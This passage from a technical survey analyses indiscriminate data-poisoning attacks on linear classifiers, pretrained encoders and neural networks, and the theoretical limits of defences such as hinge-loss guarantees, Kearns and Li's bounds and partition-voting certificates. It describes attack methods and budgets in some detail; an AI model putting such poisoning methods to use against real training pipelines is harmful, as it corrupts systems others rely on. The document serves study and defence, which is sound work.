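| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3.6% |
| 7.7 | 0.2 | 14.5% |
| 15 | 0.1 | 50% |

Shrinking the weight has the same effect as dividing the feature values by ten did for the fixed-weight learner. The clean data's pulls on b nearly cancel, and a little poison moves the boundary a long way. Clean data would not reveal this problem in this example, since the boundary stays at the midpoint without poison.

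Koh and colleagues found a similar trend on Enron. They built each attack for a learner with λ = 0.09, then kept the poison points fixed and trained with λ from 0.009 to 0.9. Against the filter on distance from the class mean, which removes the same poison points whatever the learner's λ, test error generally rose with λ. They conclude that their attacks do not exploit overfitting, because stronger regularisation would then have reduced the damage. They attribute the trend to a heavily regularised model being unable to fit both the poison and the clean data well. They suggest that defenders might want to regularise less than they otherwise would.

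The result has two weaknesses. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.09 by validation on clean data, so part of the higher error at 0.9 may be ordinary underfitting. At low λ, the poison no longer matched the learner. Error at λ = 0.009 fell below 10% under the influence attack but still reached 22% under the min-max attack, so the lower figure reflects the limits of the influence attack more than the robustness of the learner. Stronger regularisation could also help the loss defence catch poison designed for a smaller λ.

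Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and SVMs with a nonlinear kernel to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each with weak and with strong regularisation. The attacker could add up to 125 poison points to the 500 training images, a budget of 25%, and the attack was optimised separately for each model. Every type of learner was more vulnerable when weakly regularised, and the significance tests imply that this held in at least nine of ten random splits of the data. Results were similar on a face-recognition task with 300 training images, though the difference for logistic regression was not significant.

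Demontis and colleagues explain that weakly regularised models are more vulnerable because the attacker's gradient, which measures how fast the validation loss changes as a poison point moves, is larger for them. For an SVM, this gradient is proportional to the weight that training gives the poison point, and strong regularisation keeps that weight small. They therefore recommend simpler models that still perform well on the original task.

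The two studies can be partly reconciled, because they cover different ranges of regularisation strength. Demontis and colleagues set regularisation through a constant C that multiplies the summed training loss, which corresponds to λ = 1/(Cn). Their linear SVMs, trained on 500 examples, use λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.00002. The first value lies inside the range that Koh and colleagues tried, and the second is 450 times smaller than the smallest value in it. Damage could be high at both extremes, because a nearly unregularised model trained on a small sample fits individual poison points, while the data only weakly determine the boundary of an over-regularised one. This is only a plausible reading, and feature scales differ between the datasets, so equal values of λ don't mean equal regularisation strength.

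Demontis and colleagues also found that poison transfers best between models with similar levels of regularisation, which helps to explain the results on Enron. An attack built for λ = 0.09 should do less damage to a learner with a much smaller λ, even if that learner is just as vulnerable to an attack built for it. Settling the question would take an experiment that optimises the attack separately for each λ on the same dataset, with a small budget.

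Suya and colleagues state that their results and conclusions are insensitive to λ, but they do not report the runs behind this. Their conclusions are about which datasets are more vulnerable, and these could hold even if the individual numbers changed a lot. Enron's error of 22% at λ = 0.009 is still far above any error they measured on the three robust datasets, except on Adult, whose base error is already 21.5%. Their statement is therefore compatible with both of the other studies, unless it is taken to mean that λ has no effect on damage.

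### When hinge loss provably withstands poison

Distant poisoned points can defeat hinge loss minimisation, but only if the clean data don't offset their influence enough. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* makes this condition exact. All examples, clean and poisoned, lie in a ball of radius 1. The clean data have a margin γ*, meaning some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with every clean point at least γ* away from it. The learner minimises the hinge loss over weight vectors of length at most 1/γ, where γ ≤ γ*.

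The clean data must also meet the "dense pancakes" condition described earlier. Stated exactly, it requires that for every direction, all but a share β of fresh clean examples have at least a share ρ of the clean training points within a distance τ of them, measured by y·x along that direction. Finally, let H be the length of the longest vector that can be formed by summing y·x over some subset of the poison points. If the training set has n points in total, of which a share η is poison, the trained model is correct on at least 1 − β of the clean distribution whenever τ ≤ γ*/2 and

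(1 − η) ρ √(γ*² − τ²) · n > H.

The lemma behind the theorem requires τ ≤ γ/2, which is stricter if the learner may use weights longer than 1/γ*.

The left side is the minimum pull of a misclassified point's clean neighbours towards the correct classifier, and the right side is the maximum pull the poison can exert in the opposite direction.

An attacker who may place points anywhere in the ball can align them all, so that H equals the number of poison points. With τ = γ*/2, the condition then becomes

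ε < 0.87 ργ*.

For a 3% budget and ρ = ½, the margin must be at least 0.07, or 7% of the radius of the ball. Making the region open to poison ten times as wide divides both γ* and the budget the theorem covers by ten. The budget needed to reverse the Gaussian classifier, 2/u, is also inversely proportional to distance.

The theorem also covers other losses with bounded slope, with H multiplied by the steepest slope L. The slope must be at least 1 in size for all margins up to ½ and zero for margins above 1. Logistic loss meets these conditions only after it is rescaled and flattened above a margin of 1, which gives L of about 2.65 and divides the tolerated budget by the same factor. The guarantee does not cover a loss that is capped at large negative margins, because its slope is zero there.

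Attackers who can only change labels are much weaker. If each class is a mixture of a few well-behaved distributions spread evenly over d dimensions, the mislabelled points face in many different directions and mostly cancel, so H is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. Hinge loss can then tolerate a constant share of wrong labels with almost no loss of accuracy, provided the margin is a constant factor above 1/√d. This fits an experiment by Koh and colleagues, in which adding test examples with flipped labels to the training set was much less effective than attacks that also choose the features.

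The guarantee is harder to apply to the benchmarks because real classes usually overlap a little, and clean points that violate the margin count as outliers along with the poison. The result that extends the density condition from the distribution to a training sample also requires at least (8/ρ)·d·log(1 + 2/τ′) examples, where τ′ is the extra distance allowed. For Enron, with 5,116 features, that is more than ten times the 4,137 emails available. The proof needs density only along the direction of the trained model, which is easier to check on a clean validation set, so a developer can avoid part of this problem.

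Long and Servedio proved in 2011 that, without the density condition, a learner that minimises any convex surrogate can in the worst case keep its error below e only if the share of bad examples is at most of order eγ*. For an error of 1%, that share is about a hundredth of the margin γ*.

Hinge loss can also fail when the noise changes only labels. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) shows this for noise that flips each example's label with a probability below some fixed bound. For every such bound and every scaling of the hinge loss, there is a distribution on which the learner's error stays a fixed amount above the best possible, however much data it has. Hinge loss tolerates adversarial label changes, which include this kind of noise, when the margin is large enough. It probably fails here because data spread evenly in all directions around the boundary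 have no useful margin.

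## Hypothesis class and feature representation

A linear classifier works on whatever features the learner gives it. In image recognition, the developer usually passes each image x through a fixed function φ, such as all but the last layer of a neural network, and trains a linear model on φ(x) rather than on the raw pixels. Changing φ changes the hypothesis class, the set of models the learner can choose from. It also moves both the clean points and the attacker's points, so Sep, SD and Size all change. Regularisation narrows the hypothesis class without moving the points.

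The Gaussian task with means of ±2 and σ = 1 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the learner trains an unregularised SVM with an unconstrained weight on one of three features: x, x³, or x clipped to [−3, 3]. On clean data, all three classifiers put the boundary at zero and have a base error of 2.28%.

| Feature | Sep/SD | Sep/Size at u = 6 | Smallest u at which a 3% budget reverses the classifier |
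|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4.0 | 0.33 | 67 |
| x³ | 1.6 | 0.06 | 7.8 |
| x clipped to [−3, 3] | 4.4 | 0.64 | no u is large enough |

Cubing stretches large values far more than small ones. It moves a poison point from 8 to 512 but the class means only to ±14. Clipping moves poison at any distance to 3 or −3, and reversing the classifier then takes a budget of about 64%. Every threshold on x is also a threshold on x³, so the learner can express the same prediction rules with either feature. The vulnerability differs only because the loss depends on distances in the new feature.

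Vulnerability also differs between learners on the same real data. Lu and colleagues compare three models on ten-digit MNIST under TGDA, their 2022 attack, in which the attacker adjusts the poison by estimating how the retrained model would respond. A 3% budget lowered accuracy by 2.79 points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a fully connected network and 1.11 for a convolutional network (CNN). Although the networks lost less under TGDA, much less accurate versions of all three models exist. Overwriting the trained weights directly, with a change no larger than the weights themselves, cut accuracy to 21%, 31% and 13% respectively. TGDA did not find training data that leads to such models.

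### Truck against ship

Suya and colleagues tested whether better features make a task harder to poison. They trained LeNet, a small CNN, and ResNet-18, a much deeper one, on CIFAR-10. They saved ResNet-18 after different numbers of epochs, used each saved network as a fixed feature extractor, and trained a linear classifier on its features to tell trucks from ships. The attacker could use any feature vector whose entries lay between the smallest and largest values in the clean data. This limit represents a simple filter that the learner could set up using some clean images.

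Both ratios rose and the error increase fell with deeper networks and longer training. The Pearson correlation between the error increase and each ratio was −0.98, or −0.97 without LeNet. Suya presents this as a way to make models more robust, but calls the findings preliminary.

The design favours this result, because the extractors had already trained on the truck and ship images with their labels. This training pulls the features of each class together and pushes the classes apart. In the extreme case, every truck has one feature vector and every ship another. The attacker's box then spans only the gap between these two points, and Sep/Size reaches its maximum of 1. An unregularised SVM fitted to the clean data would have margins between −1 and 1 throughout the box, so the poison could add at most 2ε to its training loss. Misclassifying a whole class would give a loss of at least ½, so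 a poisoning budget below 25% could do no damage. The box shrinks as the clusters tighten, so this experiment can't separate the effect of Sep/Size from that of Sep/SD.

Suya and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after removing trucks and ships from the pretraining data, which is closer to how developers use pretrained models. Better extractors still went with less damage, but the correlations were weaker:

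| Correlation with error increase | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Training epochs (ResNet-18 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes in the pretraining data | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.95 |
| Both classes withheld | −0.66 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Both classes withheld, ResNet-18 only | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

Suya and colleagues attribute the drop to the two ratios no longer always moving in the same direction. A correlation of −0.66 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level with nine extractors or fewer, and they describe their sample as limited. The number of epochs tracks the damage about as well as either ratio. Anything that improves steadily during training would do the same, so the experiment is better evidence that longer pretraining helps than that the ratios explain why. A developer would also have to check the base error, since features learned without any trucks or ships may separate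 them poorly.

### Linear classifiers on pretrained encoders

In the truck and ship experiment, the attacker chose feature vectors directly. Real attackers submit images, which the extractor turns into features. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied this case. Its extractors were trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to matching inputs, such as two altered copies of one image. The extractors stayed frozen while the learner trained a linear classifier on their features.

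The attacker altered copies of clean images and kept their labels. Gradient cancelling, a refinement of the KKT attack, optimises the poison images until their gradient cancels that of the clean data at a chosen bad classifier. In feature matching, the attacker first finds harmful feature vectors and then looks for images that produce them. The table gives the accuracy lost at a 3% budget when the poison images must resemble real ones. The feature matching results exclude poison images with abnormally large pixel values.

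| Encoder (pretraining data) | Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss, gradient cancelling (points) | Loss, feature matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SimCLR (CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo (ImageNet) | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Vision transformer, MoCo (ImageNet) | CIFAR-10 | 98.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP (images with captions) | CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
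| ResNet-50, MoCo (ImageNet) | CIFAR-100 | 79.9 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo (ImageNet) | PatchCamelyon | 79.1 | 11.0 | 15.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the damage varies little between encoders. The vision transformer makes about a sixth as many errors on clean data as the MoCo ResNet-50 but loses nearly as much accuracy under attack. ResNet-18 has the worst clean accuracy but is among the least damaged. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of which encoder resists poisoning, at least when resistance is measured by the increase in error.

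Lu and colleagues conclude that a classifier is more vulnerable when its encoder was pretrained on a different dataset, and suggest that the shift between the datasets is a large factor. But the ResNet-18 encoder also differs from the ImageNet encoders in its architecture, pretraining method and image size, and it produces 512 features, while ResNet-50 produces 2,048. Any of these differences might contribute to the gap in vulnerability.

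The largest shift is to PatchCamelyon, where the classifier labels images of lymph node tissue as containing cancer or not, and the damage there is more than twice that on any other task. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the shift, but they also used only 5,000 training images for this task, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10, which is about 2.4 examples per feature instead of 24. Dogfish and Enron, which have fewer examples than features, were also among the more vulnerable datasets. Running the CIFAR-10 attack with 5,000 training images would help separate the two explanations. Sep/SD and Sep/Size for each encoder would also help, but Lu and colleagues do not report them.

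The permitted region makes a much larger difference than the choice of encoder. When the attacker could insert feature vectors directly, the same 3% budget caused a drop of 37 to 50 points across these six cases. Some of this gap may exist because no valid image produces the attacker's target feature vectors, and the rest may come from a weak search for images, since Lu and colleagues found that current attacks can't reliably turn target features back into ordinary-looking images. If the real region is much smaller than the box in the truck and ship experiment, that experiment overstates the damage an attacker limited to images could do.

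A few extreme poison images can account for most of the damage. With the MoCo ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the feature matching attack lowered accuracy by 21.5 points. Removing the 181 of 1,500 poison images with abnormally large pixel values reduced the drop to 7.2 points.

### When the attacker alters every image

Studies of unlearnable examples also compare representations. In these studies, the attacker adds faint noise to every image, and the model learns the noise instead of the image's content because the noise is easy to associate with the label.

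Pretraining weakens this attack, and freezing the pretrained layers weakens it further. Lu and colleagues report that noise from a standard method lowers the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 94.8% to 19.9%. A network that starts from contrastive pretraining on CIFAR-10 and keeps all its layers trainable drops from 95.2% to 68.8%. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder drops from 89.7% to 82.2%. This 7.5-point loss is only slightly larger than the loss feature matching caused with a 3% budget.

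Freezing layers shrinks the hypothesis class, and the effect on poisoning depends on which layers the learner freezes. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) applied five noise methods to CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 12–18% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. For a pretrained network, it was 43–79% when the learner froze the first two of its four blocks and 12–43% when the learner froze the last two. Wang and colleagues argue that pretrained early layers pass on the structure of natural images and filter out the noise.

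The ranking of datasets can change with the representation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on data with the same standard noise:

| Pretrained network | Loss on CIFAR-10 (points) | Loss on CIFAR-100 (points) | Loss on SVHN, photographs of house numbers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.3 | 0.2 | 53.4 |
| VGG-11 | 7.5 | 25.5 | 37.1 |

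Accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely changes with ResNet-18, but with VGG-11 it falls more than three times as much as accuracy on CIFAR-10. These figures come from one noise method and don't bound the damage a better attack could do. When Li and colleagues designed noise specifically for pretrained networks, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-10, 20.8% on CIFAR-100 and 14.4% on SVHN.

### More than two classes

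The two ratios compare a pair of classes, so a ten-class task needs a rule for combining pairs. Suya and colleagues train one linear classifier per class to separate it from all the others. For each classifier, they compute the ratios against every other class separately and keep the lowest value. They then use the lowest value across all the classifiers to describe the dataset, reasoning that an attacker will use the poisoning budget on the weakest pair.

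Measuring how separable one class is from the other nine as a single group is simpler than comparing classes in pairs, but it gave misleading results. MNIST and CIFAR-10 came out about equally separable under the grouped measure, even though a small CNN classifies MNIST with over 99% accuracy and CIFAR-10 with about 70%. Averaging over nine classes hides the one that overlaps most with the class in question. The pairwise measure correctly showed CIFAR-10 as far less separable.

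The ratios given earlier for linear models on all ten MNIST digits come from this rule. In full, the results at a 3% budget were:

| Learner | Base error (%) | Error after poisoning (%) | Lowest Sep/SD | Lowest Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 7.4 | 15.4 | 2.23 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.7 | 30.6 | 1.15 | 0.02 |

The SVM's two lowest values come from different digit pairs. Both are well below the values for the pairs 1–7, 6–9 and 4–9, and the error increase of 8.0 points is larger than for any of those pairs, as expected from the ratios.

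The 30.6% error for logistic regression is less certain. Suya and colleagues attribute it to the 2022 paper that introduced TGDA, but TGDA lowered this model's accuracy only from 92.35% to 89.56% at the same budget. The higher error probably comes from gradient cancelling, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the TGDA result were used instead, logistic regression would look safer than the SVM, contrary to the ratios.

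The weakest pair also can't account for all the damage. Two digits make up about a fifth of the test images, so errors on them can add at most about 20 points, but the error of logistic regression rose by 22.9 points. A dataset with one weak pair can have the same lowest ratio as a dataset with ten, though an attacker could probably do more damage to the second.

### Neural networks

For a neural network, Suya and colleagues measure Sep and SD on the features that feed the last layer, after training on clean data. Size is harder to measure because the network's layers can turn a simple box of allowed pixel values into a complicated, non-convex set of features. Suya and colleagues mention a method that bounds each layer's output in turn and gives a convex set containing all the reachable features, but for lack of time they used the range of feature values in the clean data instead.

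The error increases come from published attacks at a 3% budget. The table also includes the TGDA result for ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues cite.

| Dataset and network | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Base error (%) | Error increase, TGDA (points) | Error increase, gradient cancelling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN | 4.58 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | 0.24 | 0.01 | 31.0 | 4.3 | not available |
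| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.36 | 0.24 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 13.7 |

With similar small networks, the ratios rank the datasets correctly by vulnerability. CIFAR-10 has much lower ratios than MNIST, and its error increases about four times as much. The ranking is wrong under both attacks when CIFAR-10 uses ResNet-18 and MNIST uses the small CNN.

The ratios also fail to track damage within a single dataset. Moving from the small CNN to ResNet-18 raises both ratios for CIFAR-10 more than twentyfold, but the damage from TGDA rises slightly, from 4.3 points to 5.5. In the truck and ship experiment, by contrast, better features came with less damage, probably because the extractors there were frozen. When the learner trains the whole network on poisoned data, the poison changes the features as well, and the ratios describe features that the poisoned network may no longer have. Suya and colleagues expect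 the ratios to track damage more closely when the learner keeps a pretrained extractor fixed, because the poison can't affect it.

Measuring Size by the range of the clean features could also be misleading, because a poison image may land outside that range, and by different amounts for different networks. ResNet-18's high Sep/Size might therefore be a poor guide to how far poison images can reach.

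Weak attacks are another possible explanation. Replacing TGDA with gradient cancelling raised the damage to the MNIST network from 1.1 points to 9.6, so the TGDA result had badly understated the network's vulnerability. A better attack might raise MNIST's figure above CIFAR-10's. Suya and colleagues say the mismatch needs systematic study if the published attacks are already close to the best possible.

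Measuring damage relative to base error, instead of as an increase in error, would not make the ratios agree with all the results. Gradient cancelling multiplies the error by about 13 on MNIST and by about 4 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which agrees with the ratios. But under TGDA, the relative measure makes MNIST look more vulnerable than CIFAR-10 with the similar small networks. This contradicts the ratios, whereas the increase in error agreed with them.

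## Damage that no learning algorithm can avoid

The same poison does different amounts of harm under different losses, features and networks, so part of any measured damage comes from the learner. The rest comes from the task and would remain even under the best possible learner. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li worked out how large this unavoidable damage can be.

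They use the malicious noise model, in which an adversary chooses each training example with probability η and the learner otherwise receives a clean one. This gives an average of η/(1−η) poison points per clean point, so a budget of ε = 3% corresponds to a noise rate of η = 2.9%.

### Two worlds with the same training data

The argument has five steps.

1. Take two hypotheses, A and B, that the learner can't rule out in advance. They disagree on a region that holds a share q of the clean data and agree everywhere else.
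2. Suppose A is correct. The attacker draws new examples from the region, as many as there are clean ones in it, and gives them B's labels.
3. Suppose instead that B is correct. The attacker does the same with A's labels.
4. Either way, the learner sees equal numbers of A's and B's labels in the region, and the same data outside it. Nothing in the training set depends on which hypothesis is correct, so the learner behaves the same in both worlds.
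5. On every example in the region, the trained model contradicts either A or B. Its error if A is correct plus its error if B is correct is therefore at least q, so in one of the two worlds it is at least q/2.

The attack needs a budget of q, the fraction of the data on which the two hypotheses disagree, so an attacker with a 3% budget can use any pair with q of at most 3%. Every poison point has the features of a plausible clean example but the wrong label. Allowing poison points in a larger region therefore doesn't help the attacker, and an outlier filter has no unusual feature values to detect.

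Suppose 10,000 clean examples have one feature spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the true boundary is at either 50 or 53. The attacker adds 300 examples between 50 and 53 with the wrong labels, so the learner sees 600 examples there, half from each class. Putting the boundary at 50 or 53 risks an error of 3%, while putting it at 51.5 gives an error of 1.5% whichever boundary is true.

That compromise isn't available when the disputed examples are identical. Suppose 3% of the training emails are copies of one newsletter, and the attacker adds as many copies with the opposite label. A filter that gives every copy the same label is wrong about all of them in one of the two worlds, so its error there is 3%. Kearns and Li's proof uses single points of this kind, so their bound is the full ε. A filter that tosses a coin for each copy has an expected error of 1.5% in both worlds.

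*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that when some hypothesis in the class labels the clean data perfectly, a learner with enough data can guarantee an error close to ε if its model must give fixed answers, and close to ε/2 if the model can randomize its answers. These guarantees are the best possible in general, but if no points are heavily repeated, a model with fixed answers can also get close to ε/2.

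The learner that makes the fewest mistakes on the combined data reaches ε. As the discussion of zero-one loss showed, poisoning can't raise its error by more than ε above that of the best clean model. This gives a reason for using ε as the threshold for an effective attack, since any larger increase depends on a weakness of the particular learner or on a shortage of data.

With unlimited emails, a learner could avoid at least 28.9 of the 31.9 points that the SVM loses on Enron at a 3% poisoning budget. But Enron has fewer training emails than features, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of the training set, including the poison, and low training error guarantees little about new emails. It is an open question how much of the damage a better learner could avoid with the existing data.

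The limit of ε also assumes that the learner sees examples of both classes. Kearns and Li show that poisoning can do far more damage when the learner trains on one class alone. For example, suppose a spam filter trains only on legitimate email, which includes ten rare kinds of message that each make up 3% of it. All spam is of an eleventh kind, which the attacker adds to the training set at the same 3%. The filter then cannot distinguish the spam from the ten rare legitimate kinds. If it accepts all eleven kinds, it lets through all of the spam, and if it rejects them all, it loses 30% of legitimate mail.

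### How much the learner may assume

The unavoidable damage depends on which worlds the learner has to allow for. The Gaussian task with means of ±2 and σ = 1 is an example, although its classes overlap and no classifier is perfect. In such a task, the attacker can make two worlds look alike if their distributions differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

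Suppose the learner knows only that some threshold is best. The data could come from the two Gaussians, where the best boundary is 0, or from the same distribution with every label between 0 and 0.73 swapped, where the best boundary is 0.73 and the base error is still 2.28%. The two distributions differ by 3%, so an attacker with a 3% budget can make them indistinguishable to the learner. Any learner's error is therefore at least 1.5 percentage points above the base error in at least one of the two cases.

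A learner that knows both classes are Gaussian with σ = 1 can rule out the second world. The attacker could instead try to hide a shift of both classes in the same direction, and 3% poisoning is enough to hide a shift of 0.075. If the learner places its boundary midway between the two possible positions, its error rises by less than 0.01 points.

### When a good learner can escape entirely

The argument does not establish any unavoidable damage if hypotheses that disagree on the clean data always disagree on more than a fraction ε of it. Suppose the correct hypothesis labels all n clean points correctly, and every hypothesis that errs on any of them errs on more than εn. If the attacker adds at most εn poisoned points, the correct hypothesis makes at most εn mistakes on the combined data, which is fewer than any hypothesis that errs on clean points. A learner that minimises mistakes on the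 combined data therefore returns a model with no clean errors, so any damage at this budget comes from using a different learner.

Linear classifiers rarely meet this condition on their own, even when there is a wide gap between the classes. A boundary can always cut a small piece off the edge of a cluster, so it can disagree with the correct boundary on an arbitrarily small share of the data. But if that second boundary were the correct one, it would pass through a dense cluster, with no gap around it. A learner that may assume a gap on both sides of the true boundary can therefore rule it out.

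Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, works this out exactly for data made up of K equally common clusters, each lying wholly on one side of any boundary that respects the gap. Two such boundaries can only disagree on whole clusters, so the disputed share is a multiple of 1/K. At a 3% budget, the argument works only if K is at least 34, and Li gives an example with 34 clusters. One cluster sits apart from the other 33, the rest of the data leave its label open, and the attacker contradicts all of its labels. Any learner then has an expected error of about 1.5% for one of that cluster's two possible labels.

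When the clusters are fewer and larger, a simple learner resists the attack if it can tell which cluster each example belongs to. It labels each cluster by majority vote of its training examples, so the attacker has to outvote an entire cluster. With two clusters of equal size, that takes a budget of 50%. On the same data, a linear learner with hinge loss can fail completely at a 3% budget if the attacker is allowed to place points far enough out.

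A gap between the classes in the clean data therefore protects a task only if the groups of similar examples are larger than the poison budget. On Enron, a 3% budget is 124 emails. If the label of a group of 124 or fewer similar training emails can't be inferred from the other emails, an attacker can make it ambiguous by adding similar emails with the opposite label, however far the group lies from the other class.

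### What efficient algorithms achieve for linear classifiers

Minimising mistakes is computationally hard, so the limits above may be out of reach in practice. Kearns and Li gave a general way to build an efficient learner that tolerates some poison. Their method takes an ordinary learner that needs s clean examples, runs it many times on random samples of that size, and keeps the model that makes the fewest mistakes on further data. With s = 1,000 and a noise rate of ln(s)/s = 0.69%, about one in a thousand of these samples contains no poison, so a few thousand runs will very probably include a clean one.

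This works for any distribution, but the share of corrupted examples it tolerates shrinks as the number of features grows. Later researchers raised that share by making assumptions about the clean data. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) reviews the main steps. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) assumed that the points are spread evenly over a ball, or more generally that they follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, which has a single peak, tails that fall at least exponentially fast, and the same spread in every direction. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2014) reached nearly the highest possible share under the log-concave assumption.

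Other researchers assumed a margin γ between the clean points and the true boundary, with the data scaled to a size of about 1. The table gives the tolerated poison share up to constant factors, where a is the learner's target error and d is the number of features. In every row, some linear classifier labels the clean data perfectly.

| Algorithm | Further assumption about the clean data | Tolerated share of poison |
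|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | None | a/d |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Spread evenly over a ball | a²/log(d/a) |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Isotropic log-concave | a³/log²(d/a) |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | Isotropic log-concave | a |
| Long and Servedio | Margin γ | aγ√log(1/γ) |
| Plain hinge loss | Margin γ and log-concave clusters | γ |
| Shen | Margin γ and log-concave clusters | A constant |

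An assumption about the data doesn't always improve the rate. Ignoring constants, at a target error of 1%, the 2009 result for the ball is better than the assumption-free rate only above about 1,200 features, and the log-concave result is better only above about four million.

Shen's tolerance stays constant as the target error shrinks. This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's lower bound, because Shen assumes a margin and at most 64 equally common clusters. Under these assumptions, two boundaries that respect the margin disagree on at least 1/64 of the data if they disagree at all.

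Shen's algorithm first looks for weights on the training examples that keep the variance of the weighted data small in every direction. Poisoned examples that pull hard in one direction increase the variance in that direction, so they tend to lose weight. The algorithm then minimises the weighted hinge loss. Because the poison's remaining pull is limited, the clean neighbours of a misclassified point can outweigh that pull, as in the hinge-loss guarantee described earlier.

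The constants are far from practical. The theorem tolerates a noise rate of 1 in 2³², or one poison point in about 4.3 billion examples. The margin must be at least 16·log(2/a) times the largest standard deviation that the theorem allows a cluster in any direction, where a is the target error. For a 1% target error, that is a factor of 85. If each class were one cluster with that spread, Sep/SD would have to be about 170, while no benchmark in the seven-dataset comparison exceeds 10. For 784 features, the theorem requires about seven trillion training examples. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, but notes that this approach can't get close to a noise rate of one half.

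Li traces part of this limit to the variance test. Suppose a few genuine clusters lie far from the centre, and the attacker places a share η of poison among them at a distance of σ/√η, where σ is the typical spread. At a noise rate of 2.9%, that distance is 5.9σ. The poison adds exactly as much variance as the test allows, and the algorithm can't tell it from the genuine points nearby. It pulls about six times as hard as the same number of points at distance σ. A test based on fourth powers would detect it, because distant points raise the fourth power far more than the variance. Tests with higher powers take much longer to run, and even with them the tolerated rate doesn't approach one half. These limits apply to this family of tests, and other efficient algorithms may avoid them.

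Many words in text data are irrelevant, which makes sparse linear classifiers, which use only s of the d features, relevant too. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) shows that these classifiers can also be learned under a constant rate of malicious noise, again assuming a margin and concentrated data. The number of examples needed grows with s² and only with a power of log d. This could suit a spam filter that uses a few informative words, though the assumptions are no closer to matching the Enron data.

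### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The results above are about whole distributions and mostly linear classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a rule for any classification task, stated for one test example at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean training examples that some learner needs to classify the test example correctly with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that an attacker can reduce any learner's accuracy on that example to chance by changing on the order of N/n examples in any training set of size N.

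The attacker may remove examples as well as add them. The conjecture covers only "plausible" learners, which have to get the answer from the data. Some of the proofs, for example, require that swapping two labels throughout the training set swaps them in the predictions, which excludes learners with the answer built in.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three kinds of task:

- **Matching clusters to labels.** The inputs fall into k known groups, and each group has its own label. Learning takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker who changes about 1/k of the data defeats any plausible learner.
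- **Memorising.** There are m inputs with unrelated labels, so an example of one says nothing about another. The same holds with m in place of k.
- **Gaussian classes.** Each of k classes follows a Gaussian with the same spread in all directions and an unknown centre. Learning takes on the order of k/Δ examples and the attack changes about Δ/k of the data, where Δ is small when the test point is almost equally far from the two nearest centres.

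In the third case, the attacker makes the data look as if the second-nearest centre were closer to the test point than it is. For the task with means of ±2, poisoning about 3% of the data is enough to do this for test points within 0.075 of the boundary, which make up 0.8% of all examples. For a test point at the centre of its class, the attacker must poison nearly half of the data. These figures ignore the constants in the conjecture.

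The link between n and the amount of poison a learner can tolerate comes from comparing two distributions that require different predictions. If they differ by δ in total variation distance, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/δ clean examples, while changing a share δ of the training set makes one look like the other. This is Kearns and Li's argument, applied to an attacker who alters examples instead of only adding them. Their resampling method also gives an early form of the opposite bound, since a learner that needs s clean examples can be made to tolerate a poisoned share on the order of ln(s)/s.

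In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), Balcan, Blum and colleagues show that a learner can guarantee a prediction only where all hypotheses with low enough error on the training sample agree. If these hypotheses disagree on a test point, no learner can guarantee its prediction there, even if it can guarantee most others.

### Certificates from voting over partitions

The conjecture implies a limit on what any defence can do, and a simple defence may already come close to it. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) splits the training set into k parts with a fixed hash function, trains one model on each part, and predicts by majority vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 400 of 500 models vote for the winning label and 60 for the runner-up, an attacker must add or remove at least 170 examples to change the prediction.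 This guarantee is a certificate, meaning that it holds against every smaller attack.

Splitting the training data into more parts lets DPA tolerate more poison, but leaves each model with less data. If a model needs about n examples to be reliably right, the N training examples can be split into about N/n parts, so DPA tolerates on the order of N/n changes. If the conjecture is true, no defense can tolerate more than that order of changes, and the best way to strengthen DPA is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

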